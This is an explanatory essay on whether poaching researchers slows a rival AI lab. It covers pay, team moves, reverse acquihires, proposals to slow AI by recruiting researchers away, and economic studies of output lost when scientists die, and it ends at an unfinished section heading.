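# Can Poaching Researchers Slow a Competitor's AI Program?

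## What poaching is and what it would mean to slow a lab

Poaching is recruiting people who work for a competitor, one by one or as a team. It happens in most skilled trades, but it has become unusually expensive in artificial intelligence (AI) because few researchers and engineers know from experience how to build the largest models, and most of them already work for one of a few companies. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the best level of the day. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete for the same kind of people in China. When a researcher changes employer, the organisation they leave is the source lab and the one they join is the hiring lab.

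Usually the hiring lab just wants the person, but sometimes it also wants to deprive the source lab of them. In an interview for 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an employee of a large Chinese technology company described a list of a competitor's ten most important people. His company approached each of them with a job and offered to help those who declined find investors for a startup. The aim was to weaken the competitor either way. Whether it would depends on what work these people do and how much of that work goes with them when they leave.

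### From an idea to a released model

A large language model starts with pre-training, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, the lab then trains the network further on smaller, more carefully chosen material so that it follows instructions or writes working software. Both stages require compute, the computing power labs use to train, test and run models. A frontier pre-training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

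Most of the research happens before that run begins. Someone proposes a change, such as a new network design or a different mix of training data, and tries it on a small model. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the team repeats the test at several sizes, discards most of the ideas and checks that the rest work together. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, computer-generated training data, basic research and models that were never released.

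The final run needs constant attention too. For his session at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026), the engineer Sam Foreman planned about half an hour on starting a run and about an hour on keeping it going through hardware failures, using saved checkpoints and restarts. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises a podcast in which OpenAI staff described a similar experience. They began planning a year before training, launched with problems still unsolved, and spent part of the run hunting for a fault that produced several seemingly unrelated symptoms. When the team voted on likely causes, the fewest votes went to the real one, an error in a simple summation inside a widely used software library.

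Some of what people learn this way is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from practice and that documents do not fully convey. A baker can write down the exact amounts of flour and water and the kneading time, but a novice who follows the recipe will still make bad loaves for a while, because the baker stops kneading when the dough feels right and cannot say exactly how that feels. Training a model also depends on this kind of judgement. One member of the GPT-4.5 team said of judging from noisy signals whether a run is healthy that "you are at times reading tea leaves". According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pre-training for Google's Gemini 3, said his team often picks a slightly worse version of an idea because it is simpler, since every complication adds to the risk of later problems and the team can accept only so much risk.

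Few people have led such a run because there have been few of them. Borgeaud put his pre-training team at 150 to 200 people, and only a handful of people on any such team make the large decisions. Universities cannot provide this experience, and most companies cannot afford the runs. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who says only about a dozen firms in China can still sustain heavy pre-training. Another headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in the country could lead a large pre-training effort.

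Headhunters profit from scarcity, so that figure deserves some suspicion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the opposite incentive when Meta was making offers to his staff. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that he told CNBC that many thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, are capable of this kind of work. The two claims are compatible because the headhunter was counting people who could lead a run now, while Altman was counting people who could do such work if somebody found them. Capable people take time to become experienced, so a lab that loses a training lead has to wait unless it has a deputy ready.

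### How people move, and at what price

In the simplest form of poaching, one researcher accepts a competitor's offer. The researcher's current lab can delay the move with a noncompete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to noncompetes of six to twelve months on full pay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

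In a team move, several colleagues leave together or follow one another within weeks. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had brought about 20 OpenAI staff into her startup, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it. A team that moves together keeps what economists call team-specific capital, the productivity that a group gains from having worked together and loses when it breaks up. The colleagues who stay behind lose some of it. It often becomes clear only later whether a departure was a single hire or the start of a team move, as when two colleagues followed the Nobel laureate John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2026.

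An acquihire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires the leaders and core team, usually with a licence for the technology, but does not buy the company. Google's deal of more than $2 billion for Noam Shazeer and part of his Character.ai team, mentioned in Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), was a reverse acquihire. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

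Individual pay packages make the headlines, but they are the least reliable numbers in the subject. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, repeats a report that Meta offered one startup founder $250 million over four years. Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone received one and said the sum combined different kinds of pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

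Company accounts are more reliable. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 staff an average of about £2.3 million each in salary and equity in 2025, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to a Guardian report cited in IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). That average includes sales and policy staff, and researchers earn the most. 宁明亮Seerning argues that employers set such pay based on what they would lose if a rival got the person. If so, a large offer is evidence of what the company making it fears, but only weak evidence of how much the lab losing the researcher would suffer.

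For the traffic between labs, the best recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies through public information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published the results. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Each of the four was still hiring more people than it lost:

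| Lab | Hires for every departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 |

宁明亮Seerning cites figures from the data provider People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. These figures cover a narrower job category than Zeki's and perhaps a different twelve months, so both counts may be right, but they give quite different impressions of Meta. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, which reflects rapid hiring rather than departures. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the year, and steady growth at that rate would produce a median tenure of about nine months even if nobody left.

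### Loss, gain and the pace of the field

A researcher's move can change three quantities, and people who say that poaching "works" often do not specify which one they mean.

The source lab's loss is the progress it no longer makes because the person left. It includes the person's own work, the tacit knowledge nobody else there has, and any team-specific capital that goes with them. The loss can shrink as others learn the job. The person's continued contact with former colleagues can also offset the loss by bringing some knowledge back to the source lab, which economists call reverse knowledge flow.

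The hiring lab gains extra progress, partly from the new researchers' labour and partly from learning by hiring, the knowledge that a firm gains from people who bring it from their last employer. That knowledge could be worth a lot where most of the money goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who already knew the answers could repeat a result for a fraction of the cost. They reasoned that a company trailing the leaders should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of its compute to final runs, and they looked for signs of this in the accounts of two such Chinese companies. MiniMax fitted the prediction, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai, at 12.3%, did not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. They were also testing every route by which ideas travel, including publications and rumours, so hiring would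 explain only part of any saving.

The pace of the field is how fast the best available models improve, whoever makes them. It can rise when a researcher moves to a lab with more compute or a better-suited team, and when one lab's know-how spreads to others. It can fall if the move breaks up a productive group and nobody rebuilds it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these differ. Two labs, Alder and Birch, both start the year at 100 points on some measure of model ability and improve by 10 points a month. Then a team leaves Alder for Birch.

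| What happens | Alder's monthly gain | Birch's monthly gain | Alder after a year | Birch after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 10 | 10 | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| Alder slows, Birch gains nothing | 9 | 10 | 208 | 220 | 12 |
| Alder recovers at once, Birch speeds up | 10 | 13 | 220 | 256 | 36 |
| Alder slows, Birch speeds up | 9 | 13 | 208 | 256 | 48 |
| The same, and know-how spreads to both | 11 | 15 | 232 | 280 | 48 |

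When Alder slows and Birch speeds up, the gap between them grows to 48 points. The field has still sped up, because the best model in the world is at 256 instead of 220. In the last row, Alder is 48 points behind but still better off than if nobody had left.

Suppose, as in the table, that Alder loses *L* of progress each month, Birch gains *G*, and each lab also gains *S* from spreading know-how. The gap grows by *L* + *G* each month, because *S* cancels out, while the labs' combined monthly progress changes by *G* − *L* + 2*S*. An observer therefore cannot infer from a widening gap that the source lab slowed down, since a large *G* would widen it even if *L* were zero. An investor in Birch may care only about the gap, but someone who wants AI to develop more slowly should care about the combined pace, which a successful raid could increase.

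Researchers who change labs can affect the pace of work, and they also bring habits from their old lab's safety culture. A safety culture is an organisation's shared habits and rules for noticing, reporting and acting on danger, even when that requires sacrifices.

### Signs that a lab has slowed

Poaching has slowed a lab if the lab reaches a given level of capability later than it would have if the poached researchers had stayed. Nobody can observe when it would have reached that level, so observers rely on indirect signs, each of which is misleading on its own.

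A delayed release is the most visible sign that a lab has slowed. But OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project about two years before launching the model, so whatever a lab ships in the months after a departure is largely the work of people who have since left. A lab can therefore look healthy for a year after a serious loss. A lab with no staffing problem can also hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons. Delays may also cause departures, since people leave labs that are already struggling. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, blamed Google DeepMind's troubles that summer partly on models that were already late.

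A lab's rank on public tests is easy to see, but it can be a misleading measure of whether the lab has slowed. Rank is relative, so Alder drops to second place in every row of the table where anybody moves, including the two in which it never slowed. Labs can also tune models to do well on the tests, which lets a weakened lab hold its place for a while. A lab's rank also depends on how much compute it has. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of the Google-designed AI chips it will ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. If Google's models slip over that period, an observer who looks only at rank and departures will blame the departures for what may be a shortage of chips.

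A drop in results, such as published papers, is probably the worst measure of a slowdown in frontier AI, though it is the most natural one for people who study scientists. Google DeepMind tightened its internal review in 2025 and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. Its paper count could therefore fall with no change in the research. Zeki's staff think the stricter rules may also have made the lab less attractive to researchers, in which case departures would rise and publications would fall without either causing the other.

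Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one alone. Suppose a lab's releases came later and it ranked lower on new tests it could not have prepared for, while its compute kept pace with its rivals'. If this decline began a year or so after a training team left, and not before, poaching would be a likely explanation. It would be even more likely if similar labs that lost nobody had kept to their old pace.

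## Four answers and the reasons given for them

People with a stake in the question have given four answers. Some say that losing key people slows a lab, and others say that a strong lab recovers. A third group thinks poaching mostly spreads know-how and so speeds everyone up. A fourth focuses on whether the people who move were the careful ones. Someone can hold several of these views, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expressed the first two in a single memo.

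### Losing key people slows a lab

In late June 2025 Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI within days, according to press reports that Axios (2025) summarised. Chen wrote to his staff that weekend that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He added, in a part of the memo printed by Quartz, that he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to colleagues who had offers, and that OpenAI was revising its pay. The company was about to give everyone a week off, and another OpenAI leader warned that Meta would use the break to press people into quick decisions while they were isolated.

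The view that raids like this slow a lab depends on two things already described: few people have run large training projects, and a team that breaks up loses some of its productivity. Chen's memo also shows that a raid can hurt a lab even if nobody leaves. A research chief who spends the weekend on counteroffers has less time to direct research, and the money spent on keeping staff could have bought compute. The pressure continued after that summer. In December Chen said on a podcast that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to recruit, as Fortune (2025) reported.

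Chen was in a good position to judge the harm, but he was writing to people he wanted to keep, and the passages the press quoted don't estimate any delay. The comparison with burglary is also a little misleading, because researchers who join Meta leave behind the code, the experimental results and colleagues who share much of their knowledge.

The case is stronger for small companies, which may have no one ready to replace a person who leaves. In February 2026 the US senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the two federal antitrust agencies to investigate reverse acquihires, which they called "de facto mergers". *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), published by Warren's office, lists the three deals. Meta hired the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and took a large minority stake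 in the company. Google hired the founders and research team of Windsurf, which made a coding assistant. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder and president.

Weeks after its deal, Scale AI cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". The senators argue that such deals remove a competitor while avoiding the review that a merger would get. They are worried about prices and innovation once the small firms have gone, not about the speed of AI, so they could still object even though Scale's engineers may well have become more productive at Meta.

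### A strong lab recovers

In the same memo in which he described a burglary, Chen called the fight with Meta "the side quest". He wrote that OpenAI's real task was to turn compute into intelligence, and that many more supercomputers were due later that year. If progress depends mostly on compute and on an organisation that knows how to use it, a lab that keeps both can replace the people who leave.

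Altman made a similar case in public. According to *Employment Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, he said that counteroffers of more money and greater responsibility had limited the losses and that OpenAI's "best people" had stayed. He also doubted that Meta would gain much, saying that trying to copy OpenAI "basically never works" because the copier is always heading for where its competitor used to be and never learns to innovate. *Employment Negotiations* adds that a team of stars is prone to infighting and that rivals had already hired researchers away from Meta's own unhappy AI division. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) likewise urges scientific institutions to build collaborative, mission-driven structures instead of chasing stars.

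Altman's remark about the best people is hard to test because he chose who counted as the best after he knew who had stayed. His point about copying is more substantial, but it concerns what the hiring lab gains. Even if Meta learned nothing useful from its recruits, losing them could still hurt OpenAI.

Google is a harder case because it lost more senior people. On 5 August 2026 it announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up daily management of Google DeepMind, and that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to found a company called Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. Shazeer and Jumper had already left. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Google had "amazing talent, world-class compute" and AI products with a wider reach than any competitor's. Google published his message on its blog as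 *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum* reprints much of the text. Pichai cited 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app, 900 million downloads of Google's Gemma models and high demand for Flash, a version of Gemini. He also had a successor to Hassabis ready in Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team.

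Google also arranged to keep some benefit from Dean's departure. It is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, sells it computing and will work with it on a framework for machine learning research. Knowledge usually flows back to a researcher's old lab informally, but Google made this exchange part of a business deal. A lab can do that when a researcher leaves to start a company, but hardly ever when the researcher joins a rival.

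Pichai's figures don't show that Google DeepMind was still developing models as fast as before, because users and downloads lag behind research even more than releases do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target and that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of the reshuffle.

Another view is that the departures did little harm and the lab was in trouble anyway. In *谷歌AI人事动荡*, the Chinese technology writer 肖圆 (2026) traces both the late models and the resignations to an old conflict inside Google. DeepMind began as a research institute with its own mission, but Google now needs Gemini for its search, cloud and phone businesses. Limited staff and chips therefore go to whatever those businesses need most urgently. If this is right, replacing the people who left would not bring the models out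 any sooner.

### Poaching spreads know-how and speeds everyone up

The third answer comes from *Regional Advantage* (1994), in which AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, compared Silicon Valley with the cluster of computer companies along Route 128 near Boston. Both regions had been leaders in electronics. The Boston firms were large, secretive and self-sufficient, and their engineers tended to stay. Californian engineers changed jobs often and kept talking to former colleagues, so what one company learned soon reached its neighbours. Saxenian argued that this was a major reason Silicon Valley adapted when the industry changed in the 1980s and Route 128 did not.

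Ronald Gilson, a law professor, proposed in a 1999 article that the difference came partly from the law. California refuses to enforce most noncompetes, while Massachusetts enforced them. In his account, an employer does best if its own engineers cannot leave while everyone else's can, so where the law allows noncompetes, every employer uses them. Knowledge then stops circulating, and all the firms may end up worse off than if none had used the contracts. No firm can fix this alone, because a firm that frees its own engineers loses them without being able to hire anyone else's. A state that refuses to enforce the contracts frees every firm's engineers at once.

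Californian employers did not always welcome that freedom. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a suit in which thousands of former employees accused them of agreeing not to recruit one another's staff, according to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. The case fits Gilson's account fairly well, since the companies could not keep their engineers by contract and allegedly tried to keep them by private agreement instead.

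For AI labs, this answer corresponds to the last row of the Alder and Birch table, but applying it to the pace of the field requires one more assumption. When a researcher moves from the leading lab to a weaker one, the weaker lab may only learn what the leader already knew, which narrows the gap without improving the best model in the world. The best model improves faster only if the hiring lab can do something the source lab could not, for instance because it has more compute or can combine two labs' methods, or if a closer rival pushes the leader to hurry.

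Governments that fear the spread of know-how and economists who praise it both argue that researchers carry knowledge with them when they move. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China acquires American technology through hacking, purchased data and intercepted communications, and by poaching talented people for their specialised knowledge. His example was the Thousand Talents programme, through which the Chinese state recruited scientists working abroad. Zegart and Johnston, who studied the careers of researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, call the return of scientists to their home country "a key mechanism for strategic knowledge transfer". A government needs to know whether its own researchers would have learned as much if the visitors had never come, and Lohn lists losses without answering that question.

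### What moves is the attitude to risk

Some researchers leave because they think their lab is taking too many risks, as several of OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and published his letter to colleagues, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the *New York Times*. Hitzig cited "deep reservations" about OpenAI's advertising plans and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit in the same week, but the timing doesn't prove that they left over safety.

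If the researchers who leave are more cautious than those who stay, the source lab may become less careful even if its research does not slow, and a rival that hires them may become more careful. Someone who mainly wants AI to be safe would then worry more about which researchers move, and where, than about how many.

People who share the fear disagree about whether lab employees should quit. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a short, angry post on an internet forum, urges them to resign at once. A commenter who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% nevertheless advised them to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, and that it would be better to have worried people inside the lab when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause. The original poster replied that employees should strike or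 form a union now.

This argument partly repeats the dispute between the first two answers. If replacements are nearly as good, as the second answer implies, the lab moves just as fast after a cautious researcher resigns, but it is a little less careful. If a skilled person is hard to replace, resigning slows the lab for a while, which may be worth the loss of one careful researcher. So the case for staying gets stronger the more easily labs recover, although both sides often argue as if this were only a question of conscience.

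The best recent evidence that staying at a lab can have an effect is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that lab employees published in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Twelve hundred former employees would have been very unlikely to get that endorsement. But the signers asked for the means to slow down later, so the companies gave up little by supporting the statement, and nobody had to stop work.

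### Hiring people away in order to slow AI

A researcher poached by another company keeps building frontier models there. Some writers who fear advanced AI have proposed getting researchers to quit that work altogether. They reason that if a lab slows when it loses people, the field should slow when every lab loses them.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gave the idea its best-known defence in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who thought AI might kill everyone had barely considered trying to delay it. Her suggestions included persuading researchers to stop, paying them to stop even if they weren't persuaded, and moving people and money from dangerous research to other research. She thought the economic pressure behind new technologies was weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria,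 but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Society has also held back valuable technologies out of caution, as with nuclear energy and genetically modified food.

A month earlier, in *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) had recommended talking directly with the researchers building advanced AI, some of whom had never heard the main arguments about its dangers. They thought more people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, should switch to buying time. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that he was quite a bit more pessimistic.

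The most expensive version is in *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a forum post that proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each, about $1 billion in total, to spend three months on alignment. Anyone who solved the problem would get another $100 million. The post predicts that they will fail, and the aim is for them to find out for themselves that the problem is hard and say so afterwards.

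That budget is now out of date. The post assumes that only about 20 researchers in industry earn too much to accept. Meta reportedly offered a startup founder $250 million over four years, or about $15.6 million every three months. Even at more ordinary pay, the researchers who matter most to a frontier lab would now lose money by taking part.

Commenters on the post had other objections. One expected the thousand researchers to each come back with a different argument that they had solved alignment, because nobody can state the problem precisely enough to prove them wrong. Another pointed out that labs would be furious at losing key staff for three months and might threaten to fire anyone who accepted. Somebody suggested placating employers by spreading the leave over two years, with only 125 researchers away at any time. That would keep whatever persuasive value the scheme has but give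 up most of the direct slowdown. According to the post itself, the publicity might also persuade more people to join the race.

A more general objection is that the most careful people would be the first to leave. Grace attributes a form of it to the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that pressure to slow down would work best on friendly and careful American companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first". Others told her that any delay would be pointless because it would last only a few years. Grace replied that people in these debates tend to treat every force as either irresistible or worthless, when the real effects are finite. A few years could be worth a great deal if safety researchers used them well.

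The effect also depends on the sizes of the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 500 on making it safe. If 100 move from the larger group to the smaller one, the larger loses 1% of its staff and the smaller grows by 20%. Unless those 100 are exceptional, the move mainly increases safety research and hardly delays capabilities work. Causing a delay therefore requires recruiting the few people who lead large training runs, and they are the most expensive to recruit.

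*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, involves no payment. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable models for some number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier lab, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, made the same promise. A website would publish the running totals and keep the names secret until the condition was met. This would keep signers from walking out alone, but they could still be fired, and a foreign researcher on an American work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. The author acknowledges that Chinese researchers might face worse.

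One commenter explained why the pledge has to include the labs that trail the leaders. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, OpenAI's best model then scored 160 and Meta's 155, and the leaders' scores were rising by 13.6 points a year. Meta was therefore about four and a half months behind. If every researcher at the leading lab had quit and Meta had kept improving at the usual rate, the field would have lost no more than those four and a half months. For the same reason, ordinary poaching from one lab can delay the field by no more than the time a close, unharmed rival needs to catch up. If the rival hires the people who left, the delay is probably shorter.

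The commenter also said that progress might depend mainly on compute and data, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author answered that labs still needed their researchers but that a walkout might not matter for much longer. "Pacing the Frontier" gives a reason to think so, stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

### The facts in dispute

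Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew how much a lab loses when a key researcher leaves, and for how long. Chen and Altman were describing the same departures, and neither gave a figure that an outsider could check. Economists have better data on university science. The best-known study, *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of eminent scientists who died. Death also ends phone calls and advice, so the study's findings probably overstate what a lab loses when a researcher moves to another lab across town.

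It is just as uncertain how much knowledge a researcher takes to a new employer and how much returns to the old one. Altman thinks copying fails, Lohn thinks it works well enough to threaten American security, and Saxenian would expect both employers to learn something. A Danish study of research staff who changed firms is useful here because it measured how patenting changed at both the old and new employers.

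The value of barriers depends on both of those quantities. Semafor reports that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek to secure its technology, much as it does for nuclear scientists. It also cites Bloomberg's warning that the rules could make it harder for those companies to keep prized engineers. Zwetsloot, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that American limits on Chinese researchers will generally fail to reduce technology transfer unless allies join in, and that broad limits would endanger an American advantage in attracting them. If the leading labs are only a few months apart, a researcher who sits out a year-long noncompete may arrive with knowledge the new employer already has, but the old employer will still have denied a rival that person's labour for a year.

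Whether a safety culture moves with people is the hardest of these to measure, because a lab's habits may depend more on its rules and leaders than on any researcher who could be hired. A cautious person who joins a careless lab might change it or might adopt its habits. The call to resign and the advice to stay both assume that individuals make a difference, so both would be mistaken if leaders and rules matter much more.

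## How much output is lost when a key researcher goes

Resignations are weak evidence of how much output a lab loses when a researcher leaves, because struggling labs lose people anyway and rivals recruit people whose projects are going well. Several teams of economists have therefore studied deaths. When a scientist dies suddenly at 50, neither the scientist nor a competitor chose the departure. If the output of the scientist's colleagues then falls below that of similar people who lost nobody, the death is very probably the cause. Other economists have studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists for a similar reason.

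In these studies, economists mostly measured output by counting papers and patents, which is fair for the university scientists and industrial inventors they followed but a poor measure for frontier labs.

### The people left behind

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) searched a list of 10,349 eminent American life scientists and found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. On average, they had published about 140 papers and had 47 co-authors. The study traced 5,267 of the co-authors, all on the staff of US medical schools, and paired nearly all of them with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had lived. It compared how the output of the two groups changed, which cancels out anything that affects both, such as ageing or the growing number of journals.

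After the star's death, the co-authors' yearly output, weighted by journal standing, fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The loss built up slowly, became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and was never recovered. The economists suggest that the co-authors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that the loss may not have hurt them until their next grant application, since grants ran for three to five years.

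Azoulay and colleagues concluded that when a star died, the co-authors lost a source of ideas and not just help with the work. Output clearly fell more among co-authors who worked on subjects similar to the star's, and there were signs of a larger fall after the death of a heavily cited star. Those who had worked most with the star should have lost the most if only the star's help was missing. They did a little worse than other co-authors, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Losses were no larger when the star had a lot of grant money.

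Their figure of 5 to 8% is a weak guide to what an employer loses, because the average co-author had last published with the star nine years before the death and only about 12% worked at the same institution. Those who did lost no more output than the rest. The economists could not tell whether this was because nearness does not matter or because the institution made up for the death, for instance by giving the survivors laboratory space.

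Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied a situation closer to that in a company. They linked American patent records to tax data, found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then followed 14,150 co-inventors of those who died and 13,350 co-inventors of the living counterparts. After eight years, the first group earned 4% less than it otherwise would have, and its patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

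After an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors' patents fell by about 9% over the whole period, but patents they made without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss was joint work that never happened. The loss was larger where the two had worked together for longer and more recently. Jaravel and colleagues take this as evidence that partners get better at working together with practice, which would explain why a survivor could not simply replace the dead partner with somebody equally good. Survivors also lost more when the dead partner had been the higher earner, and when the partner had earned less, the loss was too small to detect.

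The study also covered 13,828 inventors who had worked for the same company as an inventor who died but had never invented anything with them. These colleagues lost nothing, and their patenting rose slightly, perhaps because the death freed up a promotion or a budget. So a lab that loses a researcher should expect the damage to fall on a few close collaborators, with hardly any elsewhere in the lab. If a rival hires those collaborators as well, the lab loses their output too, but fewer of its remaining researchers are affected.

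### When the employer fills the gap

Companies, unlike co-authors at other universities, have a reason to repair the damage from losing a researcher. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that matters, using career records of about 150,000 inventors in Germany, including 845 who died unexpectedly. The dead inventors' collaborators filed about 2% fewer patents over the following five years. The loss came entirely from collaborators at other workplaces, who filed about 5% fewer. Collaborators at the same workplace showed no fall, and the estimate is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 2.5% unlikely.

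The German economists think an employer that needs the project to continue has to offer something to the people who already know the work. Their evidence is indirect but consistent with this. Colleagues of the dead inventor were more likely to be promoted within a year, though only where the death had vacated a senior post. They were also much less likely to leave in the first six months, mainly those who had shared most of their patents with the inventor and so could best take over.

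This is the best support in the economic literature for the view that a strong lab recovers, but it covers only the colleagues' output. The employer still lost whatever the dead inventor would have produced, and any money or staff it used to fill the gap came from some other project, which may have suffered.

The American results also point the other way. Jaravel and colleagues found about the same loss among pairs with one partner at a university and the other at a company as in their whole sample, which implies that sharing an employer did little to protect the American survivors. The two teams defined an employer differently, by tax number in the United States and by site in Germany, but that seems unlikely to explain the different results. German firms may have been better at keeping and promoting the right people.

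### Young companies and whole fields

Company size and age matter too. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used US census records of startups founded between 1990 and 2015. It compared each of about 25,000 startups that had lost a member of their first-year team to an early death with a closely matched startup that had not. It counted the three best-paid people present from the start as founders (or, if one person owned the firm, the owner and the two best-paid staff) and everyone else on the payroll in the first year as early joiners.

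Losing one early joiner lowered a firm's jobs and revenue by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. Losing a founder did more damage and made the firm much more likely to close within a year. But when someone hired in the second year died, the firm recovered in two to three years. The economists think the first people in a company work out its routines and keep much of that knowledge in their heads, so a replacement cannot pick it up.

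The 6% would not apply to a lab with thousands of employees, because few of these firms did anything like AI research and one death in a ten-person firm removes a tenth of the staff. The contrast between first-year and second-year hires probably does apply to new AI companies, which have no older routines to fall back on. These companies can also lose many people at once, as the AI startup Adept did when it lost most of its staff in a single deal.

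*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the most relevant study of how losing a key researcher affects the pace of a whole field. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and uses software that groups papers by subject to identify the 3,076 narrow topics they had been working on. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers on those topics, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Because the collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the increase from everyone else had fully made up for the decline by five years after the death.

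Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had not previously worked on the topic. They brought ideas from elsewhere to its central questions, and their papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous person. The stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel and another three had edited a journal.

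If AI worked like this, losing a star could reduce a lab's output without reducing the field's. But the economists warn against applying the result to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work, and frontier AI is that kind of science. A newcomer with a good idea about pre-training cannot test it at full scale without a frontier lab's compute. The nearest equivalent would be inside the lab, where a departure could free chips for colleagues whose proposals the star had opposed.

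### How a resignation differs from a death

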